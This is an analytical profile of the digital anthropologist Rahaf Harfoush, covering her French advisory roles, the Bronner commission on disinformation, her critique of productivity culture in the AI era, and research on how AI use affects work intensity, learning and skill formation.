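# Rahaf Harfoush on AI, Work and Culture, and the UN Advisory Body on AI

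## Harfoush's career and advisory work in France

Rahaf Harfoush is a Canadian author, consultant and speaker who works in France. She describes herself as a digital anthropologist, someone who studies how people's behaviour, beliefs and relationships change as they live with digital technology. Her early work dealt with social media and company data. More recently she has turned to artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on work, learning and public debate. She has also advised France's National Digital Council, a French commission on disinformation, and the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI.

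### Career and books

Harfoush earned a business degree in Canada in 2006, according to Ivey Business School's *Rahaf Harfoush*, and two years later joined the digital media team of Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. Her first book, *Yes We Did* (2009), is an insider's account of how that team used social networks and how they changed campaign strategy. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Rahaf Harfoush*, she also worked in Geneva as associate director of the World Economic Forum's Technology Pioneers programme, where she helped choose promising start-ups.

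*The Decoded Company*, which she wrote with Leerom Segal, Aaron Goldstein and Jay Goldman, came out in early 2014. It argues that companies study their customers with rigorous data but manage their employees by intuition, and that they would make better decisions and have happier staff if they analysed both with the same care. *Hustle and Float* (2019) is about the conflict between a culture of non-stop productivity and the creative work that companies want from people. There is a slight tension between the two books, because an employer could use the data collection recommended in *The Decoded Company* to enforce the busyness criticised in *Hustle and Float*.

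Harfoush is executive director of the Red Thread Institute of Digital Culture, which is her own firm. *Rahaf Harfoush*, from the chief executives' association YPO, calls it a think tank and special projects agency. The French disinformation commission introduced it as a digital consulting company that she had founded.

It is harder to establish which of her other posts are current, because her biographies disagree. Speakers Associates, a speakers' agency, still lists her on the faculty of Sciences Po in its 2026 biography, *Rahaf Harfoush*. She taught a course on innovation and emerging business models at the Paris university. SXSW's 2025 festival biography, also titled *Rahaf Harfoush*, describes the teaching in the past tense, and is the better guide because SXSW notes that participants supply these descriptions. The Oxford Internet Institute lists April 2021 as the start of her visiting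 policy fellowship and gives no end date. The missing end date is weak evidence that the fellowship continues, because the same profile lists her as a member of a French council that no longer exists under that name. Speakers Associates also lists a research affiliation with Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

Harfoush's fourth book has not yet been published. Bryan Wish, introducing a podcast interview with her, announced *Humane Productivity* for 2023, but in 2026 Speakers Associates still described a book in progress, by then on humane productivity "in the age of AI". Harfoush also teaches an online course called *Humane Productivity*, which the University of Miami advertises.

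### What a digital anthropologist does

"I study the impact of technology on culture," Harfoush told Wish. She watches how people behave online, collects cases from working life and draws on other people's studies. When she introduced her book *Hustle and Float* on the website Product Hunt, she wrote that she had spent three years asking why ambitious people act against their own creative interests even though they know better. She looked for the answer in biology, history and media narratives. An AudioFile reviewer found the audiobook full of stories about creative workers who slept under their desks and then burned out.

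University anthropologists use the same name for something narrower. Saka (2026), in *My Digital Anthropology Readings for the Fall 2026 Semester*, sets out a course at Istanbul Bilgi University that begins with ethnography, the close description of a group's life from inside it. The first class presents cultural relativism and reflexivity as methods that students must learn. Cultural relativism means understanding a practice on its own terms before judging it, and reflexivity means accounting for the researcher's own part in the findings. The University of Oxford's *Professor Miriyam Aouragh* describes a digital anthropologist who studied the arrival of the internet in Palestine, then activists' use of social networks in Lebanon and Palestine, then the Arab revolutions in Morocco and Syria. Because readers of such work know which places and people the researcher studied, they can ask whether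 the findings would hold elsewhere.

Speakers Associates advertises Harfoush's work as "grounded in fieldwork" but names no site, group or period. Her method is closer to that of an essayist who reads widely and has seen many companies from the inside. Her observations may still be right, but this method limits what they can support. Stories of people who burned out can show how burnout happens, but not how many others worked the same hours and stayed well. When she makes a general claim about workers or society, the evidence comes mostly from the studies she cites or from later research by others.

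### The National Digital Council

Harfoush entered French public life in February 2021, when she joined the National Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, or CNNum), an independent commission that advised the government. A decree created the council on 29 April 2011, according to the French national library (BnF) entry *France. Conseil national du numérique*. The prime minister appointed its members on the proposal of the minister for digital affairs. According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the council had seventeen members with two-year terms in 2021, plus four parliamentarians named by the presidents of the two houses.

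The Conseil national du numérique (2021) issued a press kit on 11 February with a short statement from each new member. Harfoush wrote that she was delighted to support France's digital agenda and was particularly interested in the ethics of AI, the digital revival of rural areas, and stronger cybersecurity. The council's later publications are collective, and twenty people signed the best known of them, *Civilisation numérique*, which came out in February 2022.

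In that book, the council bases a demand on a history of digital technology. Following the philosopher Michel Serres, it counted digital technology as humanity's third great transition, after writing and printing. It thought this one came so fast that societies had no time to decide what they wanted from it. The early internet raised hopes of open knowledge and wider democracy. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance followed in June 2013, and later the Cambridge Analytica affair and the attack in Christchurch, which killed 51 people and which the gunman broadcast live. Meanwhile, a handful of companies gathered talent, data and capital on a scale the council considered unprecedented.

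The council thought the hope and the disappointment about the internet had the same source. A libertarian dislike of rules had let people invent freely, but it had also let the strongest economic powers take over. The council therefore welcomed the return of the state and reviewed the European laws then under discussion on dominant platforms, illegal content and AI. Its main demand, however, was for public debate about what digital technology should be for.

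The Conseil national du numérique supported its case for new institutions with an example from the jurist Alain Supiot. Darkness limited the working day until artificial lighting allowed employers to work people beyond their strength, and labour law eventually replaced the physical limit with a legal one. The example supports the case for institutions better than it supports the council's emphasis on debate. The co-chairs' watchword was "débattre, pour ne pas se battre", to debate so as not to fight. But in Supiot's account, conflict and social movements came between the introduction of lighting and the legal limit, and nothing in the history of labour law suggests that debate alone would have been enough.

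To hold the debate, the council's staff wrote from May 2022 to youth centres, holiday camps, festivals and public-service offices under the subject line "On vient chez vous ?" ("Shall we come to you?"), and they made more than fifty visits. In *Itinéraires numériques*, the council's account of the tour, Manenti and Magnes describe a method of observation, listening and immersion. These are terms an ethnographer would use, but Manenti and Magnes made no claim to scientific rigour or statistical value and set out to record how people felt. On some visits, people raised issues close to the rural concern that Harfoush had named when she joined. At La Réole, a small town in the south-west, they talked about isolation and about public services moving online.

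Two-year terms would have ended in February 2023. Harfoush seems to have stayed on past that date, since Manenti and Magnes, writing a year after the tour began, still list her as a member. A decree of 4 September 2025 turned the council into the AI and Digital Council (Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique). The government appointed the new members four days later, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*. The new council's photo directory includes only three people from the 2023 member list, all parliamentarians, and Harfoush is not among them. Her membership therefore ended by September 2025, although Speakers Associates still lists it.

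The successor, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, keeps the advisory role and has two co-chairs and fifteen members, all unpaid. It has made AI central to its work. In its programme for 2025–2027, the *Note d'intention*, the council promises particular attention to AI's effects on jobs and gives priority to protecting children online.

### The Bronner commission

Harfoush had been on the council for seven months when Macron launched a second body, the Bronner commission, on 29 September 2021. She joined that too. Its chair, the sociologist Gérald Bronner, studies how collective beliefs form, and its fourteen experts included historians, political scientists, lawyers, journalists and teachers. The commission published its findings in January 2022 as *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique* ("Enlightenment in the digital age").

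Speakers' biographies describe this commission as one on AI. SXSW calls it Macron's "Commission on AI's Impact on Democracy", and Speakers Associates calls it his "Enlightenment in the Digital Age" commission "on AI and democracy". "Enlightenment in the Digital Age" translates the Bronner commission's French title, which confirms that Speakers Associates means this body. The AI label has some basis, because learning algorithms help rank what people see online, but it is misleading. Macron's letter of mission deals with the internet, social networks and disinformation, and does not mention AI. The commission reported ten months before the launch of ChatGPT, and its report is not a study of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request).

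Macron's letter began from two events, the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and the growth of anti-vaccine movements in France. He gave the commission four tasks:

- to summarise what researchers know about the internet's effect on citizens;
- to propose measures in education, prevention, regulation and the prosecution of those who spread hate;
- to suggest new common spaces for democratic life online;
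- to analyse France's exposure to threats that reach it through the internet, including their history and geopolitics.

The commission wrote that false information makes up a minority of what circulates and that people can generally tell it from reliable news. People still believe some of it, partly because social networks surround news with entertainment, which does little to keep readers alert. The commission held that algorithms help to shape beliefs "sans être responsables" (without being responsible for them). It singled out three ways they do this, and Bronner illustrated each for deputies at a hearing on 2 November 2022, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2022).

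The commission called the first *éditorialisation algorithmique*, meaning that algorithms decide the order in which information appears and how often, based on how well it holds attention. Newspaper editors used to make that choice. In Bronner's example, a post that angers people draws comments from those who want to contradict it. The quarrel keeps everyone on the platform longer, and the platform sells the extra time to advertisers, so it can make the public more divided even if no one at the company wants that.

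*Calibrage social*, or social calibration, concerns what people believe others think. Everyone relies on other people's opinions, especially on technical matters they have no time to study. On a social network, people see the opinions that are already popular there. Someone undecided about a vaccine, for example, will see more arguments for the most visible side and may mistake that side's view for the general opinion. To measure this distortion, researchers have to compare platform data with surveys of what the public really thinks.

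*Influence asymétrique* means that small, highly motivated groups gain influence out of proportion to their numbers. Bronner cited research in which 1 per cent of users published 33 per cent of the content, though that figure measures only volume, and prolific users may hold ordinary views. He also cited the outsized place that far-right, conspiracist and climate-sceptic videos had for a time on YouTube, which bears more directly on extreme views.

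The commission made thirty recommendations. It proposed to limit the spread of false information rather than eradicate it, which it considered neither possible nor desirable. It said platforms should improve the design of their interfaces, correct the bias towards popular content, give more prominence to people with relevant competence, and review users' complaints more carefully to avoid removing too much. It also said influencers with large audiences should carry more responsibility. The commission wanted platforms to open their data to researchers because it found large gaps in knowledge of how common disinformation is, particularly in France, and how it affects people.

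Bronner himself put the most weight on education. He told the deputies that the best predictor of falling for false information is "lazy thinking", the habit of accepting what feels intuitively right, rather than political allegiance or level of schooling. He said practice can correct this habit and proposed teaching methodical thinking to adults as well as children. He thought this was probably the way to regulate the information market that least restricts liberty.

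Caroline Parmentier of the far-right Rassemblement National made the sharpest attack at the hearing. She objected that Bronner had described conspiracy believers as over-represented in her party, pointed to press criticism of his methods and the resignation of one of the commission's first members, and asked who decides what counts as a conspiracy theory. Bronner had partly answered her in his opening statement, where he said that groups are not wrong because they are small and that a democracy must protect minority views within the law. He was concerned that people mistake a minority's visibility for majority support. This reply works for recommendations such as teaching people to reason or opening data to researchers, which require no official judge of truth. It does not answer Parmentier's question about the recommendation to give prominence to the competent, because someone would have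 to decide who is competent.

Isabelle Périgault, of the conservative Les Républicains, doubted that the tools were to blame, since people built social networks and use them freely. She also said the commission had found algorithms "responsible" for beliefs, a word it had avoided. Her doubt has some force against a crude version of the thesis but less against the commission's, because people who choose to join a network do not choose how it ranks what they see, and few can find out. Fabienne Colboc, from Macron's own party, asked how the platforms had received the proposals and whether anyone could really act on them.

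Harfoush returned to the subject under her own name in a talk to company heads, YPO's *Rupture and Recalibration in Our New Algorithmic Reality* (2025). According to the organiser's summary, she described disinformation as a set of ecosystems whose actors have different agendas and ways of making money. She spoke of conspiracy theories that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, and urged her audience to look at the beliefs that developers build into technology. That last point goes beyond the commission's three mechanisms, which concern what algorithms do to information, not what their developers believe. She also made a stronger causal claim than the commission had, which YPO worded as "algorithmic pipelines are leading to increasing extremist political views". The commission had not gone that far three years earlier because it considered the evidence about effects incomplete, and YPO's summary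 names no study that supplies the missing evidence.

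## Productivity culture and AI at work

Harfoush's account of work, like her talk on algorithms, starts from beliefs that people absorb without examining. The central belief in *Hustle and Float* is productivity culture, which holds that constant visible activity shows a worker's value. She traces this belief to factory work. In talks in 2025 and 2026, she argued that companies are now automating productivity culture with AI.

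### Why people who know better still overwork

The book's title comes from white-water rafting, where a crew must paddle hard at some moments and float at others, and too much of either spoils the run. Harfoush told a 2021 webinar at Bayes Business School that she was led to the image by a mug with a slogan saying everyone has as many hours in the day as Beyoncé. The slogan made her feel like a failure. She then looked into Beyoncé's career and found that the singer had suffered from burnout too.

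For the book, she talked to hundreds of people who do creative work for a living, a group in which she includes lawyers and accountants as well as writers. On the podcast How to be Awesome at Your Job, she said that the high performers had all burned out at least once and had all known how to prevent it. She concluded that they had enough information, and looked for what stopped them from using it.

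Her answer combines three forces, which she calls systems, stories and self. Systems are the ways businesses came to organise and measure work. Stories are what a society tells itself about success, from the American Dream to magazine articles about getting up at 4:30 a.m. The self is the human brain and body, whose energy rises and falls over a day and a year.

Harfoush explains productivity culture mostly through stories about work. She begins with the Puritans, who believed that God had decided before people were born whether they would go to heaven. They could not know the decision, so they looked for signs of it and came to treat hard work as one. The American Dream added a promise that anyone who works hard enough will succeed. In her TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *How burnout makes us less creative*, Harfoush pointed out that this promise implies that anyone who has not succeeded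 must not have worked hard enough. The inference is logically valid, so people can reject the accusation only by rejecting the promise.

Harfoush also gives a more recent example, the 2008 financial crisis, when companies laid people off and divided the work among those who stayed. She said on the podcast that job satisfaction still rose, because people were grateful to have a job at all. Many firms never rehired, and she thinks workers continued to associate overwork with security.

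Harfoush expects little from advice to rest, because people who measure their worth by their output see tiredness as weakness and feel worse when they take a break. She uses task-management software and likes it, but says it cannot help someone who feels ashamed whenever they are not busy. She calls the public display of exhaustion "performative suffering" and gives the example of Elon Musk sleeping on the factory floor at Tesla. She doubts that anyone makes good business decisions after such a night.

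Harfoush's remedy is for people to examine where their beliefs about work came from, and she tells readers who want a quick fix to leave the book alone. Several Goodreads reviewers of *Hustle & Float* still wanted more practical advice, and one found the data and examples too centred on the United States. A more serious problem is that self-examination doesn't change workplace systems, so an employee who stops admiring busyness still has to fill in the time sheet. In her TED talk, Harfoush said that the average American employee takes only half of their paid leave, and treated this as further proof that people do not rest even when they can. But people may also leave holiday untaken because they fear the next round of layoffs, as they did in her own account of 2008, and reflection will not remove that fear if it is well founded.

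### The argument about AI

Harfoush extended the diagnosis to AI in a keynote at Zoom's Work Transformation Summit in 2025, reported in People Matters' *Creativity, not busyness, is what matters in modern work*, and in a webinar in April 2026, summarised in Nordic Business Forum's *Smarter Machines, Exhausted Humans*. Her reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The measures of productivity that offices use come from factory work.
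2. The most valuable knowledge work, meaning work whose product is thinking, is invisible to those measures.
3. AI speeds up whatever an organisation already rewards.
4. So AI, added to a workplace that has not changed its measures, brings more exhaustion.

Suppose two firms buy the same AI software. At each, an analyst writes market reports that used to take ten hours, eight for gathering and drafting and two for deciding what the evidence means. The software cuts the gathering and drafting to four hours, so a report now takes six. The first firm counts reports, so the manager fills the remaining four hours with two thirds of the next one. The analyst still works ten hours, but spends three hours and twenty minutes of them on hard decisions instead of two hours. The second firm rewards good advice, so the manager leaves the four hours free, and the analyst uses them to test the conclusion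 or to take a walk and think of a better one.

Arne Norheim, the chief executive of Azets Norway, emphasized those four hours when he opened the April webinar. He said that efficiency often moves the pressure "from the process to the person", and that the real opportunity lies in how people use the time saved. Harfoush then argued that the trouble started with productivity measures that predate AI.

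The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the new work is at least as tiring as the work AI took over. This holds in the example because AI did the drafting and left the decisions to the analyst. If AI also made more of the decisions, a firm could demand more reports without tiring the analyst in the same way.

### Factory measures and invisible work

The first premise is partly right. Harfoush said in the TED talk that an assembly-line worker clocked in and had to make a certain number of widgets, and anyone could see at the end of the day who had worked hard. Companies had no such count for writing and problem-solving, so they adapted the old systems, and the time sheet was one result. But law firms also use time sheets to bill clients, which has little to do with factories. Harfoush treats the eight-hour day as another inheritance from industry, but labour movements also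 fought for it as a limit on what employers could demand, much like the legal limits in Alain Supiot's example of artificial lighting. Discarding it as an outdated measure of output would also remove that protection.

Her second premise matters more, since a measure that began in factories might still suit an office. She told the April webinar that a count of emails sent does not capture the work of thinking through a client's difficult problem. The point is hard to dispute for counts of emails, messages or hours, but it has less force against judgements of results. Harfoush says that an account manager who finds one brilliant concept in an afternoon is more productive than one who answers emails all day, and she can say so only because somebody can eventually recognise a brilliant concept. A manager cannot see the thinking while it is going on, and so has to wait for the result and trust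 that an employee who looks idle is working on something.

At the Zoom summit, Harfoush also said that "study after study" shows knowledge workers are truly productive for three to four hours a day. People Matters' report of the talk names none of the studies. In 2021 she had told the Bayes audience that, according to science, the figure for highly cognitive roles was "nearer to six hours", again without a source. The two figures may measure different things, but she has not explained the change. A well-known 1993 study of violinists by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer does give a limit of about four hours, but for solitary practice at full concentration, which is a poor guide to a day of office work.

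The number also fits badly with her second premise. If nobody can see the most valuable thinking, then researchers who count productive hours have probably missed some of it. Her argument does not need the figure, only the premise that people cannot concentrate without limit. Anyone who wants to use the figure to set working hours would need to know which studies she means.

### Whether AI makes work more intense

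The closest test of her conclusion is a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, published in the *Harvard Business Review*. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed people on site two days a week and held about forty interviews with staff from engineering, product, design and other departments. They also followed the company's internal message channels. The company did not force anyone to use AI.

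Tom's Hardware's *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows* reports that employees who used AI took on more work. Product managers and designers began to write code, then informally asked engineers to help finish it. Employees sent prompts before lunch or while the coffee brewed, so work spread into their breaks. They also worked on several tasks at once while AI ran in the background, and had to keep checking its output. They felt more productive and busier, and many found time off less refreshing than before.

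This finding supports Harfoush's conclusion but complicates her third premise. She told the webinar that organisations use AI to reinforce what they already reward, but much of the pressure at this company came from the employees. She could answer that they had absorbed the stories described in *Hustle and Float* and no longer needed a manager to push them, and the finding does fit the book better than the webinar. There is a simpler explanation, though. Employees often said they were "just trying things", and people who discover that they can write software may do more of it out of curiosity rather than shame. It is hard to separate the two motives by observing one firm. The study also cannot show that AI caused burnout, as the headline in Tom's Hardware claims, because Ranganathan and Ye had no similar company without AI for comparison.

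A large study suggests a much smaller effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 1 per cent. Chatbots saved an average of about 3 per cent of working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week.

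The two results are compatible. Recorded hours don't include a prompt sent over lunch, and the analyst in the invented example works ten hours both before and after. But saving an hour a week leaves little time for a badly run workplace to fill, so most of these Danish workers can hardly have felt the acceleration that Harfoush describes. Humlum and Vestergaard ran their surveys in late 2023 and 2024, before companies widely used AI agents that carry out whole tasks, so the saving may well be larger now. Harfoush's conclusion is plausible for firms where AI saves a lot of time and staff can choose how to use that time, but it remains unproven as a general account of AI at work.

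### Her proposals for redesigning work

Harfoush thinks exhaustion is avoidable. She said at the Zoom summit that AI will "simply accelerate the hamster wheel" if used badly, but can help companies redesign work if used well. Her example was BNY Mellon, a bank whose engineers use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. By her account, it took over routine code and left them free to think about architecture and security. People Matters gives no measurements from the bank. Engineers in the Berkeley study had a worse experience, because AI saved their colleagues time but some of that saving became extra work for the engineers, who were handed half-finished code.

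Harfoush wants scheduling software to protect 90-minute blocks of concentration, and imagines a working day in which everyone can count on two unbroken hours. She thinks people should do creative work when they have most energy and hand the tasks they dislike to AI. She has also spoken in favour of a four-day week. At Bayes she suggested that companies test such changes in a two-month pilot. This is sensible because a sceptical employer can find out at little cost whether they work, though staff may work unusually hard during the pilot to keep a benefit they like.

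Other proposals would change what managers notice. Managers could praise a colleague who skips a meeting to pursue an idea, or ask "what did you discover or improve upon today?" instead of what someone did. That question is better, but a manager who asks it every evening is still judging people by their daily output, and some good ideas take a month to develop.

The weakest proposal is a dashboard that would use real-time data on mental fatigue to tell workers when to rest. In the same talk, Harfoush warns against "digital Taylorism", a reference to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers to get more work out of them. A live record of everyone's fatigue would let an employer monitor workers more closely than Taylor could with a stopwatch. As with the staff data recommended in *The Decoded Company*, the effect on workers would depend on who sees the record and what they may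 do with it. Ranganathan and Ye propose remedies that don't need such monitoring. Workers could send prompts in batches and receive the results once an hour, and companies could keep lunch and conversation free of AI.

By September 2026 the emphasis had moved towards the individual. Nordic Business Forum billed Harfoush's Helsinki keynote as "Rise of the Thinking Class", a session that "reframes performance as an inside job", with daily rituals and deliberate use of technology. In a statement in Nordic Business Forum's *Why the Future Belongs to the Most Human Leaders*, published before the event, Harfoush asked how technology challenges old assumptions about business and human productivity, and what a person can do to get through the disruption calmly. Rituals may help, but they treat only a symptom if an organisation's rewards cause the exhaustion. She had dismissed productivity frameworks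 as "Band-Aids" on the podcast for that reason.

### Creative leaps, direction and taste

All these proposals assume that human thinking is worth protecting because AI cannot replace it. At BNY Mellon, Harfoush said, "generative leaps remained firmly human". She said that when people and AI create together, the tools quickly supply many variations and the person supplies "direction, taste, ethical judgment". These are separate abilities, and the 2026 results have different implications for them.

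Her claim about leaps no longer holds in mathematics. In December 2026, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that an internal Anthropic model had settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. Mathematicians had posed the question, but the model found an argument that specialists had missed for decades, which is a leap by any ordinary standard.

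AI models have also begun to rival human experts in taste, at least in the narrow sense of choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for every participant, so programming skill did not affect the scores. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard. Models were scored on how much computing time they needed to match that attempt, so a model that needed ten hours where the expert needed twenty would score 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the whole range is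 above 1, the human standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn, however, chose the problems themselves, picking ones with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave AI models more say in what to study. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, then proposed and ranked 415 small experiments for another agent to carry out. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only about 5 per cent of the experiments that ran opened a new direction. The models' first choices were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. No human researchers did the same exercise, so nobody knows whether people would have opened more new directions. Kanke cites an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI labs relied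 on agents to set research agendas, though the labs may have reasons other than the agents' ability for keeping that decision.

Harfoush's view therefore holds up best on direction, though the evidence for it is thin. The results of these tests, which come from mathematics and AI research, may not carry over to her own examples. Nobody can check an advertising concept the way a computer checks a proof, and its success depends on what other people like. In ethical matters, people may want a human to answer for a decision even when a model would have decided just as well.

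### Rest as fuel

One of Harfoush's main arguments for rest is that it helps people produce more, but this argument becomes weaker if AI can do more of the creative work. She said on the podcast that her output "went through the roof" when she began to plan her work around her own energy. At the Zoom summit, she called for companies to treat energy management as "performance architecture" and imagined AI as a pit crew looking after the engine of creativity. Yet she also tells workshop audiences that their value as human beings has nothing to do with their output. Defending rest as a way to produce more still judges people by output, and by that standard a worker who takes the afternoon off and comes back with no new idea has failed at resting as well as at working.

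Harfoush's best reply is that she is making two compatible claims, one to employers and one to workers. Tired people make poor decisions, and an employer can act on that without holding any view about human worth. Workers need to hear that a bad week at work does not reflect on them as people. In her TED talk, Harfoush said she does not think productivity or better performance is bad, only that the current ways of measuring creative work make no sense. On the podcast, she added that separating her worth from her work freed her to write fiction that nobody may ever read.

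The reply does not help employees whose rest doesn't benefit their employer, and AI may put more people in that position. A company that can buy some of its judgement from a model at a thirtieth of the price has less reason to pay employees for an afternoon of reflection. Workers who still want that time would need a claim to it that does not depend on performance, such as a legal limit on working hours.

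## AI, expertise and human identity

Harfoush explains overwork through beliefs that people absorb from history and from stories about success, and she thinks they absorb beliefs from their tools as well. In her talks on AI, she also asks what happens to skill when a machine supplies the answers, and what happens to people who look to machines for love or consolation.

### Technology as a belief system

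"The technology that you use is actually the manifestation of a belief system," Harfoush told the Festival of Speech, according to an undated report by the speakers' agency JLA. She made the same point in a November 2023 keynote for Ivey Business School, saying that any technology contains "someone's idea of what the world should be like". Her example was a set of AI-generated pictures of a chief executive. Most showed men in glasses and business suits, although the prompts mentioned none of these things.

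The pictures give no reason to believe the literal claim, that somebody at the company thinks executives should be men and built the image generator accordingly. Designers do sometimes build a value into a generator on purpose, but in the best-known case Google had tuned its Gemini model to show a range of people. In February 2024, users found that it drew black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War.

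Training data are a more likely explanation. An image generator learns from many captioned pictures. If most of the executives in them are men in suits, it will tend to draw men in suits when a prompt doesn't specify the details. Harfoush's example fits this explanation well. But a pattern in photographs reflects who has held the job and whom photographers chose to show, not anyone's idea of who should hold it. The generator may also exaggerate the pattern. If men made up 90 per cent of the executives in the data and 99 per cent of those in the output, the generator would have added the extra nine percentage points. Ivey's report of the keynote doesn't include such figures.

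Harfoush is also concerned that users may conclude from such pictures that a chief executive looks like a man in a suit. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need an experiment in which some people see the generator's pictures of executives, others see pictures of a mixed group, and both groups then judge the same job candidates.

The example therefore supports a claim about data, and Harfoush has sometimes stated her idea in a way that fits that claim. HR magazine reported an undated talk she gave to the Corporate Research Forum, apparently from before ChatGPT, in which she said that biases sometimes "aren't malicious" but that "all technologies carry the views we put into them". A company that knowingly leaves a bias in place is still responsible for it, even if nobody there wanted it.

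The distinction affects how leaders can follow Harfoush's advice to make sure that their tools fit their beliefs. A leader who looks for the designer's beliefs will read the company's statement of principles, which reveals little about its data. Testing the output is more useful. For example, an organisation that uses generative AI to screen job candidates, a practice Harfoush mentioned, could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the results.

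### From searching to generating

At the Festival of Speech, Harfoush said that society is changing from a "searching culture to a generating culture". People in a searching culture look for answers, check sources and sharpen their judgement as they do so, while those in a generating culture accept the single answer that a machine gives them. For example, someone who searches for advice on back pain may find one doctor who recommends rest and another who recommends exercise, and learn from the disagreement that the question is open. A chatbot can hide that disagreement by blending the two recommendations into one confident paragraph.

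The contrast is slightly overstated. Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, so a careful user can still compare sources. Searchers were often careless too. In the Corporate Research Forum talk, Harfoush herself warned of "informational complacency" because people had grown used to services that fit them personally and had stopped caring about objectivity. Her example, an app that mixes make-up to match the wearer's skin, is a poor analogy, because a closer match improves make-up but choosing news to suit the reader does not make it more accurate. But if people had already stopped caring about objectivity, generative AI has at most strengthened a habit that search engines and social networks allowed.

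### Fifty contracts by hand

Harfoush thinks the danger is greatest at the start of a career. Experienced workers can use AI to speed up their work because they know enough to judge what it produces. Students and new employees don't yet know enough, and when they accept AI's answers they miss the practice that would teach them. In the 2023 keynote, she urged leaders to invest in "building intentional expertise", meaning that an organisation deliberately has people learn to do the work themselves before they use AI. She gave the example of a law firm that made new hires draft 50 contracts themselves before they could use AI, so that they would understand the process and be able to spot AI's mistakes.

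Suppose a new lawyer copies a clause limiting a supplier's liability from an old agreement, and a senior colleague points out that it contradicts the warranty two pages later. By her thirtieth contract, she compares the two clauses out of habit, so she notices when an AI draft contains the same contradiction. Cline (2026) describes legal training in much this way in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*. A junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior one marks it up, and the junior revises it. The junior learns by writing and being corrected rather than by reading a finished text.

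If Cline is right, the corrections matter more than the number of contracts. A recruit could satisfy the firm's rule by drafting fifty near-identical confidentiality agreements that nobody reviews, but would learn very little. The rule is also expensive, because fifty contracts at four hours each take 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, and clients may refuse to pay for drafting that software could have done in minutes. Ivey's report doesn't include the firm's name or how its recruits turned out. To learn whether the rule works, the firm would have to compare these recruits with others who used AI from their first day.

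### Trials of AI and learning

Several controlled trials have made similar comparisons, and one, in a school, confirms Harfoush's fear. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics in three groups. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students were in Turkey, and one group had only traditional materials such as textbooks. Another group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

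During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users' advantage disappeared, so a teacher who judged them by their practice sessions would have badly overestimated what they had learned.

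AI use may harm people's persistence as well as their knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved performance at first, but people who had used it then did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Liu's team suggests that these participants had come to expect immediate answers, which is close to Harfoush's idea of a generating culture.

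Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the other group.

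Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
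| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. These groups were tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so keener learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The trial also complicates Harfoush's division between experts and beginners. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so they were expert programmers but beginners in Trio, and the AI group had the lower average at every level of experience. For this reason, Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies the distinction within each person, since a professional may be using established skill in one area while still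 forming it in another. At a law firm, a partner who moves into an unfamiliar field of law may need practice without AI as much as a recruit does.

### When AI helps people learn

Other trials contradict the claim that AI stops beginners from learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use AI. Straight afterwards, all the students took a test without it. Those who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

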